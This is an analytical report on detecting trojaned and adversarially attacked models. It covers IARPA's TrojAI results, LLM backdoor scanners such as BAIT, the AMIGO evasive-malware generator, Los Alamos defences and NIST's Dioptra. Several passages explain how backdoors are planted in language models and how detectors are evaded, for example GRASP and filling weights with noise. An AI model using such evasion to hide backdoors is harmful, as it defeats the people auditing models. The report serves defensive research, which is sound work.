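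Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated confidence, so the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

ROC-AUC is a fairer measure of the detectors but less informative for a buyer, who has to choose a threshold and accept the false positives. Suppose the scores of clean and trojaned models form two bell curves of equal width. At a ROC-AUC of 0.90, a threshold that catches 90% of trojaned models also flags about 30% of clean ones. A company looking for one trojaned model among 1,000 downloads would have about 300 false alarms. At a ROC-AUC of 0.99, it would have about 22. False alarms were a much smaller burden in the TrojAI contest, where half the models contained trojans.

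### Reconstructing the trigger

One family of detectors tries to work out what the trigger looks like. Researchers call this trigger inversion. For an image classifier *f*, a common version searches for a patch pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets where the patch goes and how solid it is:

minimise the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

Here *x* is a clean image, *t* is a wrong answer the attacker might want, L measures how far the model is from giving that answer, and |m| is the size of the mask. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The detector works as follows.

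1. It takes some clean images of one class, such as stop signs, and picks a wrong answer, such as "speed limit".
2. It starts with an arbitrary patch and changes it step by step, following the gradient, until the model gives the wrong answer for most of the images. At the same time it shrinks the patch as far as it can.
3. It repeats the search for other wrong answers.
4. It compares the results. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign normally takes a large patch. If the attacker has trained a shortcut into the model, a small one will do, and an unusually small and effective patch is a sign of a trojan.

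The search resembles an ordinary evasion attack, except that one patch must work on many images. This similarity causes false positives, because clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search can find a patch that exploits one of them. Ex-Ray, a method from the team led by Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, tries to distinguish these natural patches from planted triggers. It finds the internal features that, when swapped between two classes, swap the model's answers. If a reconstructed trigger mostly uses those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. It improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%.

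The search is also slow. A model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs of true and wrong answers to search, and object detectors add many boxes per image. In the August 2022 round, scanners had ten minutes per object detection model, but several existing ones needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's ODSCAN met the limit by running each search for a few steps and continuing only with the most promising boxes. The team's K-Arm method similarly shifted effort between classes, and it cut scanning time for image classifiers by 62% to 99%.

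Text needs a different approach because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. PICCOLO, another method from the same team, represents an unknown word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger phrase, because it reports a trojan if the model reacts unusually strongly to one of the likely words. On 3,839 language models from three rounds and two newer attacks, it reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

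For large language models, the team looked for the attacker's planned response instead of the trigger. Its detector, BAIT, adds each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text almost regardless of the prompt. If the attacker trained the model to output a fixed sentence, that sentence's first token tends to make the model produce the rest. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 models, against 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Three of the 125 were commercial models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so BAIT can work without access to the weights.

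Some of the programme's researchers also showed how to defeat trigger inversion. Gradient searches succeed partly because a typical trojan also responds to inputs that only roughly resemble the trigger, which gives the search a gradient to follow. Their attack, GRASP, makes the trojan respond only to inputs closer to the trigger. It evaded gradient-based detectors and remained effective. Trigger inversion is therefore vulnerable to adaptive attacks, like the defences that Tramèr's team broke.

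### Training a classifier on the weights

The other family of detectors looks for the changes that training a trojan into a model makes to its weights, the numbers that the model learns. These detectors never run the suspect model.

1. The detector's developer collects many models of the same kind, some clean and some with trojans, and labels them.
2. For each layer of each model, a program calculates summary figures, such as the largest, smallest and average weight and the singular values, which describe the structure of a table of numbers.
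3. The developer trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart by these figures.
4. The classifier then gives any new model a probability.

Once trained, such a detector is usually fast. In most rounds, one detector checked all the models in 9 to 50 minutes, though one object detection round took 34 hours. The developer can also use the weights directly. One team subtracted the weights of a reference model, picked out the 1,000 weights that best separated clean models from trojaned ones, and fitted a simple linear formula to them.

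This works best when attacker and defender start from the same public model, since most of what remains after the subtraction is the attacker's change. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because their neurons end up in arbitrary order, so the same position in two files may hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights by size helps with this, and it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one small network that classifies handwritten digits. But sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of image classifiers based on public models.

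A method from the University of California San Diego can work without the labelled collection. It adds up the last layer's weights for each possible answer. If a trigger makes the model give the same answer for every input, that answer has to cover an unusually wide range of inputs, and its total tends to stand out. The method takes little compute, but it depends on the trigger working on inputs of every class, and many of TrojAI's triggers worked on only one.

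Large models are a problem for all detectors of this type because a trojan can spread across their many weights in changes that are each too small to stand out. The detectors also give a buyer only a number as evidence, whereas a buyer can test a reconstructed trigger immediately.

### Results by round

The table gives a leading result from each family, as ROC-AUC with cross-entropy in brackets. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no result for that family. Different teams produced the figures, so small differences between the columns mean little.

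| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 (0.34) | – |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.77 (0.47) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | 0.96 (0.26) |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 (0.48) | 0.99 (0.10) |
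| PDF malware, December 2022 | – | 0.99 (0.15) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | 0.75 (0.64) |
| Question answering, August 2023 | – | 0.97 (0.25) |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 (0.29) | 0.99 (0.11) |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 (0.65) | 0.72 (0.97) |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 (0.32) | – |

Neither family of methods did best on every task. Weight analysis did very well on the small malware detectors, but its score for object detection fell from 0.96 to 0.75 when NIST used more varied data and model designs. Both families did badly on network traffic. The weight detector's cross-entropy in that round was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving every model a 50% chance of containing a trigger, so it must have made some very confident mistakes.

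The perfect score for large language models is weak evidence, because the test set contained only 12 models and the trojans were easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it many times would complete the phrase when someone typed "mercury". NIST later made the trojans subtler. In one design, the model answers the question correctly and then adds an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. The changing wording makes this trojan much harder to find with a detector that searches for one fixed response.

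### Models the detectors were not tuned on

Four teams met the pass mark on the hidden test set in the first round. Only two of them also passed on the holdout models, which were new to the detectors but produced in the same way as the training models. Those two scored 0.225 and 0.281, while the other two scored 0.399 and 0.414 (lower is better). NIST's testers later ran detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds, which was a harder test even though the basic task stayed the same. None of the third round's detectors did well on the fourth round's models. One team's later entries transferred better, doing well on the second and fourth rounds and reasonably well on the third.

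The testers also found that detectors still worked fairly well when the model design or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A buyer usually doesn't know these settings, and an attacker can choose them. NIST warns on its *Results* page that the leaderboard scores do not indicate the general quality of a detector.

SRI had more success with agents trained to cross a grid of squares without stepping into lava. It measured how strongly each part of the scene pushed an agent towards or away from each move. Lava deters a clean agent but may not deter a trojaned one, even when the trigger is absent. SRI's detector scored 0.99 on the first set of agents and, without tuning, 0.98 on agents from new grids. It probably worked well on the new grids because it tests whether the agent has learned the purpose of the game, which is the same on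 every grid.

An attacker can also use a trojan that works only some of the time. Most of the contest's trojans worked nearly always, because NIST left out models whose triggers were unreliable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute ran the detectors on some of the rejected models. For question answering, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, they tested the four detectors with perfect scores of 1.00, and the worst affected fell to about chance. This second test again used only 12 trojaned models, but it is a good reason not to rely on the perfect scores.

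### Large language models after TrojAI

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas that still need work. They call the security of large language models an unsolved problem. Researchers have since produced better detectors, but each can be evaded by a known method or misses a kind of trojan.

Microsoft has developed a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. It lets the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in case the model has memorised some poisoned examples and repeats them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive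 rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

The scanner also works only if the model produces the trigger unprompted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Of 512 texts the model generated, only one was related to the trojan.

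Weight analysis has also progressed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary trojans, without a labelled collection of other models. The two models used were small by current standards. An attacker who knew how the scan worked could reduce its success to 0 of 16. In eight of these cases, filling one block of weights with random noise was enough, and the trojan still worked every time.

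Other researchers try to catch the trigger when someone uses it, rather than judging the finished model. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. It rejected 98.5% of prompts that contained a trigger and let through 96.6% of clean ones. The base-rate problem is much worse for checking prompts than for scanning a model before deployment. If the email assistant received a million prompts, 100 of them with triggers, LoRAScan would stop about 98 of the 100 but also refuse about 34,000 harmless requests.

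### What companies received and what they scan for

TrojAI left industry a large public collection of labelled models, including poisoned versions of Meta's Llama 2, and a method for testing detectors on hidden models. NIST published its test software and an example of a working submission, and several research teams released their detectors. NIST's *License* lets anyone use, change and redistribute the agency's software as long as they keep its notice. People who download the data don't have to report anything back, but NIST may use detectors that companies entered in the contest for its own unpublished experiments.

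Researchers have used the material. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the teams had produced more than 150 publications. He added that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for game-playing agents. He hoped for a commercial "anti-virus" for AI models, and for an independent body that would certify models as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods. But neither he nor the final report's chapter on commercial impact gave an example of a company that screens models with a TrojAI detector. IARPA had wanted software that was easy to integrate, but the public record doesn't show that industry has adopted any.

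The scanners that companies commonly run on downloaded models look for unsafe code in the model file, not for trojans in the weights. Some model files, especially those in Python's "pickle" format, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. Protect AI's ModelScan, for example, reads a file without running it and looks for unsafe instructions, such as commands to the operating system. Developers can also avoid the problem by using a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights without executable code, though those weights can still contain a trojan.

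File scanners are popular partly because they need no knowledge of how a model was trained and give a clear reason for an alarm. A weight-based detector needs a collection of similar models, which a company would have to build for each type it uses, and trigger inversion needs a lot of computing for every model. One TrojAI team suggested running the weight check on every model and trigger inversion only on the models it flagged. This would save money, but a model whose trojan the weight check missed would never reach the second stage.

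A company that finds a trojan must discard or repair the model. TrojAI's later rounds tested repairs and scored them by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the attack's success that a repair removes by the share of the model's normal accuracy that it preserves. A repair that cut a trigger's success from 100% to 20% and kept 90% of the accuracy would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On the leaderboard for repairing large language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and after its repairs the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average.

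## Tools from the national laboratories: Oak Ridge's licence and Los Alamos's published detectors

DARPA and IARPA paid outside teams for research and released most of the results. The Energy Department's national laboratories have their own researchers. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, licensed a tool for testing malware detectors to a start-up, while Los Alamos, in New Mexico, published two defences for models that process images.

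### Oak Ridge's malware generator

Security products that use machine learning to spot malware are vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters a malicious program so that it still works but passes as harmless. At the Defense Department's request, Jared M. Smith, then a scientist at Oak Ridge, built a tool to find such programs before attackers do. He named it the adversarial malware input generator, or AMIGO.

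AMIGO draws on more than 35 million malware samples, some never seen in public, according to Ballard (2023), in *New Knoxville-based start-up licenses cybersecurity technology from ORNL*. It produces altered samples that are hard to detect, along with the training information a detector needs to recognise them.

1. It runs the detector on the altered samples and counts how many get through.
2. It adds some of the missed samples to the training data, correctly labelled, and retrains the detector.
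3. It tests the new version on altered samples that it held back, and on harmless files in case the false positive rate has risen.

Smith compared the process to developing a vaccine that protects against a threat and "all the natural evolutions of the threat going forward". The comparison is probably too optimistic, because an adaptive attacker can look for kinds of change that AMIGO does not make.

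### The Navy's test of commercial detectors

Smith created AMIGO to evaluate entries in a prize contest run by the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, which looks after the Navy's communications and networks. The contest was for products that use AI to detect and quarantine threats automatically.

Oak Ridge researchers had already tested four commercial malware detectors for another study, *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020). They ran them on 3,536 files, of which 2,554 were malicious. One detector relied on signatures, which are stored patterns of known malware, and three used machine learning. Each detected between 34% and 55% of the malware. All four missed all 199 polyglots, which are files valid as two types at once, such as an image and a Java program.

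*AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested eight products for the Navy's contest on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Vendors entered four machine learning products, and the researchers added two signature-based products, a detector that examines network traffic, and a stand-alone algorithm from a security company. For each product and file, the researchers started a clean virtual machine, delivered the file, waited about 90 seconds, opened it and waited again. They ran about 2,000 trials at once and finished testing each product in 15 hours. Running all 800,000 trials one at a time would have taken about four and a half years.

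The table gives the share of malware that each product detected. The last two columns cover only programs, about 26,000 of them already public and about 1,000 that no vendor should have seen.

| Product | All malware | Public programs | Never-before-seen programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning 1 | 45% | 81% | 46% |
| Machine learning 2 | 47% | 88% | 40% |
| Machine learning 3 | 51% | 60% | 38% |
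| Machine learning 4 | 46% | 71% | 28% |
| Network detector (machine learning) | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| Algorithm (machine learning) | 60% | 94% | 60% |
| Signatures 1 | 49% | 68% | 4% |
| Signatures 2 | 65% | 77% | 4% |

Machine learning helps with new malware, but every product missed at least 40% of it, and 23% of the new programs got past all eight. Several products also detected no malware in entire file types. For example, the first product detected no malicious PDFs.

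The second signature-based product still cost the least in the researchers' simulation of a year's use, because they assumed that new and known malware do equal damage. Machine learning products began to cost less if 1% of malware was new and each new piece could do about $35,500 of damage instead of $1,000.

Bridges and colleagues describe all eight products as having near-perfect precision, which is the share of alerts that are real. But half of their test files were malicious, whereas they estimate that only 1.16% of the files on an ordinary computer are. The first product had a precision of 99% in the test and, by calculation from the published figures, a false positive rate of 0.39%. On a computer that receives 50,000 files a year, it would do much worse:

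- Malicious files caught: 580 × 0.448 ≈ 260
- Harmless files flagged: 49,420 × 0.0039 ≈ 193
- Share of alerts that are real: 260 ÷ (260 + 193) ≈ 57%

For the fourth product, which had a false positive rate of about 0.01%, the share would still be 98%. The two products had almost the same precision in the test, but one would give its users about 40 times as many false alarms.

The test had other limits. The machines had no internet connection, which ruled out detectors that query a cloud service. The researchers did not check that the malware ran properly or that every file was correctly labelled. They also agreed to keep the vendors anonymous, so a buyer can learn how good such products are in general but not which one to choose. The basic code of the test system is public under the MIT licence, and a company with enough computers could use it to run its own test.

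None of these numbers measures how well AMIGO works. Bridges and colleagues, who include Smith, do not mention AMIGO. They took most of their malware from a public collection, and the never-before-seen programs came from the earlier study. Malware that is merely new is also an easier test than malware altered to fool detectors. Neither the Navy nor the laboratory appears to have published how many of AMIGO's samples the products missed, or whether retraining helped.

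### The licence and Evasive.ai

Smith left the laboratory after six years and founded the company Penguin Mustache with the entrepreneur Brandon Bruce. By March 2023 the company had licensed AMIGO and planned to offer it as a platform called Evasive.ai.

The terms of the licence do not appear to be public. Ballard gives no fee or duration and does not say whether other companies can license the tool. Patent Leaderboard's *Jared M. Smith* lists a June 2024 patent on "adaptive malware binary rewriting" that names Smith as an inventor and belongs to UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge. The patent's title suggests a connection with AMIGO, but it is unclear whether the licence covers it.

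Releasing the tool openly would have given attackers a generator of evasive malware, whereas a company can check who its customers are. But outsiders cannot test the product, and there has been no public sign of a customer, a test result or a new version of Evasive.ai since 2023. Its inventor has become a senior manager at Recorded Future, a security company owned by Mastercard, according to The Org's *Jared M. Smith*. The product may have had private customers, as security products often do, but there is no evidence that the licence led to better detectors.

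### Detecting attacks by the shape of the data

Los Alamos researchers worked with two models that connect images with text, OpenAI's CLIP and Salesforce's BLIP. Such a model turns each image and caption into a point in the same high-dimensional space, and is trained to place matching images and captions close together. It classifies a photograph by picking the label whose point is closest to the photograph's. An attacker can change the pixels slightly so that a photograph of a cat ends up closest to "dog".

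An attacker of this kind cares only about the label. Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, assume that the altered cat therefore moves towards the dogs without settling among them, and that a set of attacked images is more scattered than a set of genuine ones. To measure the scatter they use persistent homology, a mathematical method for describing the shape of a set of points. Connect every two points that lie within a distance *r* of each other, and let *r* grow from zero. Separate groups gradually merge, and loops appear and fill in. If a feature appears at *r* = *b* and disappears at *r* = *d*, it has lasted for *d* − *b*, and the total persistence is

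Σ (d − b)^α

The exponent α sets how much weight long-lasting features get. For separate groups, with α = 1, the total is the length of the shortest network that joins all the points. Suppose three cats lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) on a flat map, and three dogs at (10, 0), (11, 0) and (12, 0).

- Before the attack: 1 + 1 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 12
- After an attack moves the third cat to (10, 4): 1 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 16

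The altered cat is now much closer to the dogs than to the other cats, so the model would call it a dog, but the total has risen by a third. The real method works in many more dimensions. It calculates one total for the images and another for the text labels, and uses the difference between the two totals as its measure.

This measure describes a whole set of images, so to turn it into a detector, the researchers calculate how much each image contributes to the mismatch. They then compare a suspect batch with a clean one in a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets come from the same source. An alarm means the batches differ by more than chance would normally explain.

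In their experiments on three standard image collections, total persistence rose steadily in nearly every case as attacked images replaced clean ones. A second measure of shape rose for some models and fell for others. For the detection test, the team compared 50 clean images with 50 attacked ones, or 100 with 100 for ImageNet, the hardest collection. They repeated each test 100 times and held the false alarm rate at 5%.

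The benefit varied widely. The best earlier method already caught almost every attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small, simple pictures. The table shows the improvement over that method on ImageNet against a standard attack.

| Model | Tiny changes (1/255) | Larger changes (4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| BLIP ViT-B/14 | 1.5% | 0% |
| BLIP ViT-B/129 | 16.7% | 0% |

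The zeros are not failures, because both methods caught every batch in those two tests.

A false alarm rate of 5% is too high for checking ordinary traffic. If a million images included 100 attacks and were checked in batches of 100, at most 100 of the 10,000 batches would contain an attack, while about 500 clean batches would set off the alarm. A batch with an attack would also usually contain only one attacked image, which is much harder to detect than 100. The method is better suited to checking a delivery of images from a single supplier, where an attacker might have altered a large share of them.

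Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New approach detects adversarial attacks in multimodal AI systems* (2025) says the method identifies threats "regardless of their origin", whether they come through images or text, which goes further than the experiments. The researchers showed that their measures change as hostile text prompts replace normal ones, but their detection rates are for altered images. The main experiments did not include adaptive attacks, which could be designed to keep the scatter low while changing the label.

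Bhattarai, Vu and Zollicoffer (2025) released the code in December 2025, so others can now test the method. It has the same title as the paper and a BSD licence, about as permissive as ART's MIT licence. There is no public evidence that any company has adopted it. Research on the idea continues elsewhere. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP to compare images with selected text prompts and look for signs of alteration. The comparison clearly separates images altered by most kinds of attack from clean ones, but those altered by two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, are harder to distinguish.

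### LoRID and the cleaning of inputs

Los Alamos's other method, LoRID (Low-Rank Iterative Diffusion), cleans every image before it reaches the classifier, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. It does not flag attacks, so an operator may never learn that one took place.

LoRID relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The method first buries the attacker's changes under random noise:

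xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

Here *x* is the image, and *a* falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps *t* increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes with it. There must be enough noise to disrupt the attack, but not so much that the image is destroyed.

*LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024) replaces one long round of noise and cleaning with many short ones. The paper's theory explains why this does less damage. For simple, normally distributed data and an ideal cleaner, the average squared error after one round is 1 − *a* as a share of the data's variance, where *a* is the share of the signal's variance left after noise is added. With a standard noise schedule, a single round of 480 steps gives an error of about 0.90. A round of 20 steps gives about 0.006, so 24 such rounds, which also total 480 steps, give at most 0.14.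 For strong attacks, LoRID first compresses the image with a Tucker decomposition, which keeps the main patterns and discards some of the attacker's noise.

The researchers tested LoRID against attackers who knew the classifier but not the cleaning step, and against attackers who knew both. The table shows the share of images classified correctly. "Trained on attacks" means a classifier that was trained on altered images and has no cleaning step.

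| Images and attacker | Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cleaning unknown to attacker | LoRID | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker knows the defence | LoRID | 84.2% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker knows the defence | Earlier cleaning method | 89.0% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker knows the defence | Trained on attacks | 87.5% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet, attacker knows the defence | LoRID | 74.0% | 56.5% |
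| ImageNet, attacker knows the defence | Earlier cleaning method | 71.2% | 44.4% |

(The paper's summary table has 54.1% instead of 59.1%, but the improvement it claims over the earlier method matches the higher figure.)

LoRID is much better than the earlier cleaning method, and a large part of its best result depends on keeping the cleaning step secret from the attacker. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks* (2025) says that LoRID "consistently outperformed other methods" in every test, but the paper's figures for CIFAR-10 do not support this. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare classifiers trained on attacks with LoRID's 88.4%, its score when the attacker does not know about the cleaning step. Those classifiers have no cleaning step to keep secret, so the fair comparison is with the 59.1% that LoRID scores when the attacker does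 know. The trained classifier scores six points higher than that, and with a larger classifier the two methods are about equal.

The tests with informed attackers required so much computation that they used only 512 images, which leaves a margin of error of about four points. For ImageNet, the attackers also had to work with approximate gradients, so a better attack might lower LoRID's score further. Running LoRID also takes a lot of computation. At the settings used against the informed attacker on CIFAR-10, it needs 480 passes through the diffusion model for each image, though it was still more than twice as fast as the earlier method.

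Vu suggested in the laboratory's announcement that developers could use LoRID to clean data before training large models. The paper tests the method only on inputs to trained classifiers, so the results are little evidence that it would protect against data poisoning. Cleaning an image would not correct a false label, for example. The announcement mentions no licence, code or outside user, and there is no public sign that a company has adopted the method.

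### A maintainer or outside scrutiny

A malware generator needs constant updates because malware and detectors keep changing. The licence gave AMIGO an owner that could fund those updates by charging customers, whereas publishing a laboratory paper would not provide that income. But the arrangement depends on one small company, Penguin Mustache. If it stops work on Evasive.ai, its customers cannot continue the project unless their contracts give them the code.

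Los Alamos has published its work, so anyone can compare LoRID's results with those of rival defences, or try to break the topological detector, without asking the laboratory or paying it. However, the laboratory's internal research fund paid for both projects, and nobody is obliged to adapt the software to new models. A company that wanted to use the detector would need engineers who understand persistent homology, and would have to choose its own alarm threshold and maintain the code.

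Oak Ridge could have combined some of the advantages of both approaches by licensing AMIGO to vetted users and publishing how it affected the Navy's eight products. It could have published detection rates before and after retraining, along with the false positive rates, without revealing how AMIGO alters a file. Buyers could then have judged whether the tool was worth paying for.

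## NIST's test platform and guidance for monitoring machine learning infrastructure

NIST gives companies a free test platform called Dioptra, along with guidance on which attacks to expect and how to organise a defence. Dioptra tests models, usually before anyone relies on them. The guidance also covers the machine learning infrastructure around a model and the period while the model is in use.

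NIST began open-source development of Dioptra in 2022 and released the first full version on July 26, 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. President Biden had directed the agency by executive order to help test AI models. NIST originally built the platform to measure three kinds of attack on image classifiers: evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, which extract information about a model's parameters or training data. Users can also measure how much a defence helps, and can adapt the platform to other models, such as speech recognisers.

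### Dioptra's parts

A user works through a web page or a Python program. Both send requests to a central interface, which places each job in a queue. A worker, which is a software container like Armory's, takes the job and runs it. A separate store holds the data sets, models and results. NIST's *Architecture Overview* explains that all of this can run on one laptop or across several machines, so that the workers can use powerful hardware. Most attack experiments need such hardware, and NIST's official test machine was a server with four graphics processors.

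NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes Dioptra as mainly a tool for running a user's own Python code in an organised, repeatable way. Armory, DARPA's testbed, comes with prepared scenarios and is quicker to start with if one of them fits. Dioptra leaves more work to the tester, but it can import existing Python packages, so the tester can use attacks from a library such as ART.

### Setting up and repeating an experiment

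Suppose a company has a model that checks screenshots of web pages for signs of phishing and wants to know how well the model withstands evasion attacks.

1. The company writes Python functions that load the screenshots, train the model, alter the screenshots and measure accuracy. NIST calls these functions tasks.
2. It registers the tasks in a plugin, which is a container for related code, and states what type of input and output each one has.
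3. It chains tasks into a reusable workflow, or entrypoint. One entrypoint might prepare the data, train the model and save it. Another might load the screenshots, search for damaging changes and save the altered copies.
4. It creates an experiment and attaches the entrypoints to it.
5. It runs a job, which is one execution of an entrypoint with particular settings, such as the largest permitted change to a pixel. The job can save files, called artifacts, for later jobs to use.

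Before a job starts, the software checks that each task will receive the type of data it expects. The user gets a warning if they have connected text to a task that expects a table, as NIST's *Entrypoints Explanation* describes. This can save the user from discovering the mistake several hours into a run.

To repeat a test, the company runs the same entrypoint with the same settings. To compare attacks of different strengths, it changes only one setting. The number of runs grows quickly. Three models, four attacks and four defence options (three methods and no defence) make 48 combinations. After a few months, people are unlikely to remember exactly what produced each result.

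According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the software tracks provenance by automatically taking snapshots of the resources behind an experiment and keeping the full history of experiments and their inputs. If a programmer rewrites an attack in March, a result from February remains tied to the February code, and an auditor can run that version again. The history starts only when the data enter Dioptra, so it can show that two jobs used the same file but not that the file was clean. Repeated runs may also differ slightly unless the company's code makes the same random choices each time.

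### Dioptra's present state

The current release of Dioptra is 1.1.0, and NIST says development continues. Users can log in with their own accounts, but NIST lists access controls as "coming soon". Their absence is a problem because NIST also recommends Dioptra for shared installations and for exercises in which a red team attacks a company's models.

NIST's Creative Commons licence requires users of the software to give credit, but not to report their tests or results. As with DARPA's tools, this makes it hard to tell who benefits. NIST told SC Media in 2024 that feedback from users had shaped the platform, but the project's documentation doesn't list any of them.

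In July 2026, NIST opened a different kind of test service, the AI Technology Evaluation. The service, which is also voluntary, gives researchers access to an isolated testbed and tests models on data their developers have not seen. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the service will begin with image analysis. The hidden data serve the same purpose as in the TrojAI contest. A company that runs Dioptra on its own machines with its own data lacks this safeguard.

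### The taxonomy and the Cyber AI Profile

A company that wants to monitor an AI system in service first needs a list of what could go wrong, which NIST's taxonomy provides. The taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and controls. An attacker might control part of the training data, the model, the queries, or outside material that a language model reads, so each of these is a possible place to monitor.

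The 2025 edition is the latest final version. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of its successor on November 9, 2026, and it is open for comment until December 18. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a separate index of them. Its title page and summary refer to "SI" (super intelligence), a term NIST now uses in many places where it used to write "AI".

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), covers how an organisation should manage the risk. The preliminary draft came out in December 2025 and builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use. The framework groups security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome in the framework, the draft proposes a priority of 1, 2 or 3 and gives sample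 considerations under the headings Secure, Defend and Thwart. The Secure part covers data and machine learning infrastructure as well as the models.

NIST held a workshop on the December 2025 draft in January 2026 and three online working sessions in April and May. It has since renamed the project, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" in November. The December draft therefore remains the latest version, and NIST has to publish another draft before the final one. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), early commenters wanted more on auditable tracking and testing, systems with several agents, and the risks of giving models tools.

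### What to record at each stage

The framework is organised by security function and the taxonomy by attack, so a company has to work out from them which records to keep for its own system. The table lists a reasonable minimum.

| Stage | What to record | What looks suspicious | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Source, date and hash of each file; who supplied each label | A file that no longer matches its hash; many labels from a few new accounts | The developer's data team, and rarely its customers |
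| Training | Versions of the code, data and starting model; settings; who started the run; accuracy by class | A run that nobody planned; a sharp fall in one class | The training team; a cloud provider sees only machine activity |
| Model storage | Hash and signature of each approved model; every read, copy and change | A changed hash; a copy sent to an unfamiliar machine | Whoever runs the file store |
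| Serving | Account, time, model version, query and answer | Many small variations on one query; a sudden change in a customer's habits | The operator; each customer sees only its own use |
| Agents with tools | The user's request, the material the model read, each tool call and its result | An action that the request does not explain | Often split between the model's supplier, the company using it and the owner of the tool |

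During data intake, hashes show definitively whether a web page has changed, but pages also change for innocent reasons. If a training list has ten million pages and 5% have changed since its publisher made it, 500,000 pages won't match, which is too many to read. The practical choice is to drop them and accept a slightly smaller data set. Hashes don't help if the attacker altered a page before the publisher listed it. They also don't help with a phishing filter that learns from users' reports. For that, the useful record is who reported each message. A thousand "not spam" reports from accounts opened last week are worth checking before the filter learns from them.

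A record of the settings for each training run lets the team repeat a suspicious one, as in Dioptra. Accuracy has to be recorded by class because an average can hide a large drop in one class. With 100 classes of equal size, a fall from 95% to 45% in one class lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. Even accuracy by class will seldom reveal a trojan. A company that starts from someone else's model has no record of how that model was trained unless the supplier provides one. Participants in NIST's working sessions asked for more transparency from suppliers.

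Model storage is the easiest stage to monitor well. The team signs each model file when it approves the model, and the serving system loads only files with a valid signature. The person who trains a model should not hold the signing key, since an intruder who took over that person's account could sign a tampered copy. Theft is harder to spot than replacement because serving machines normally read the whole file whenever they restart. One unusual sign to look for is a read by a machine that has never served the model.

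Once a model is in use, the operator needs to record the model version with each answer, because an update can change the answers as much as an attack can. Successful evasion attacks produce no error message, so someone also has to check a sample of answers against the outcomes that were later confirmed. For a phishing filter, that means reviewing messages that it let through and users later reported.

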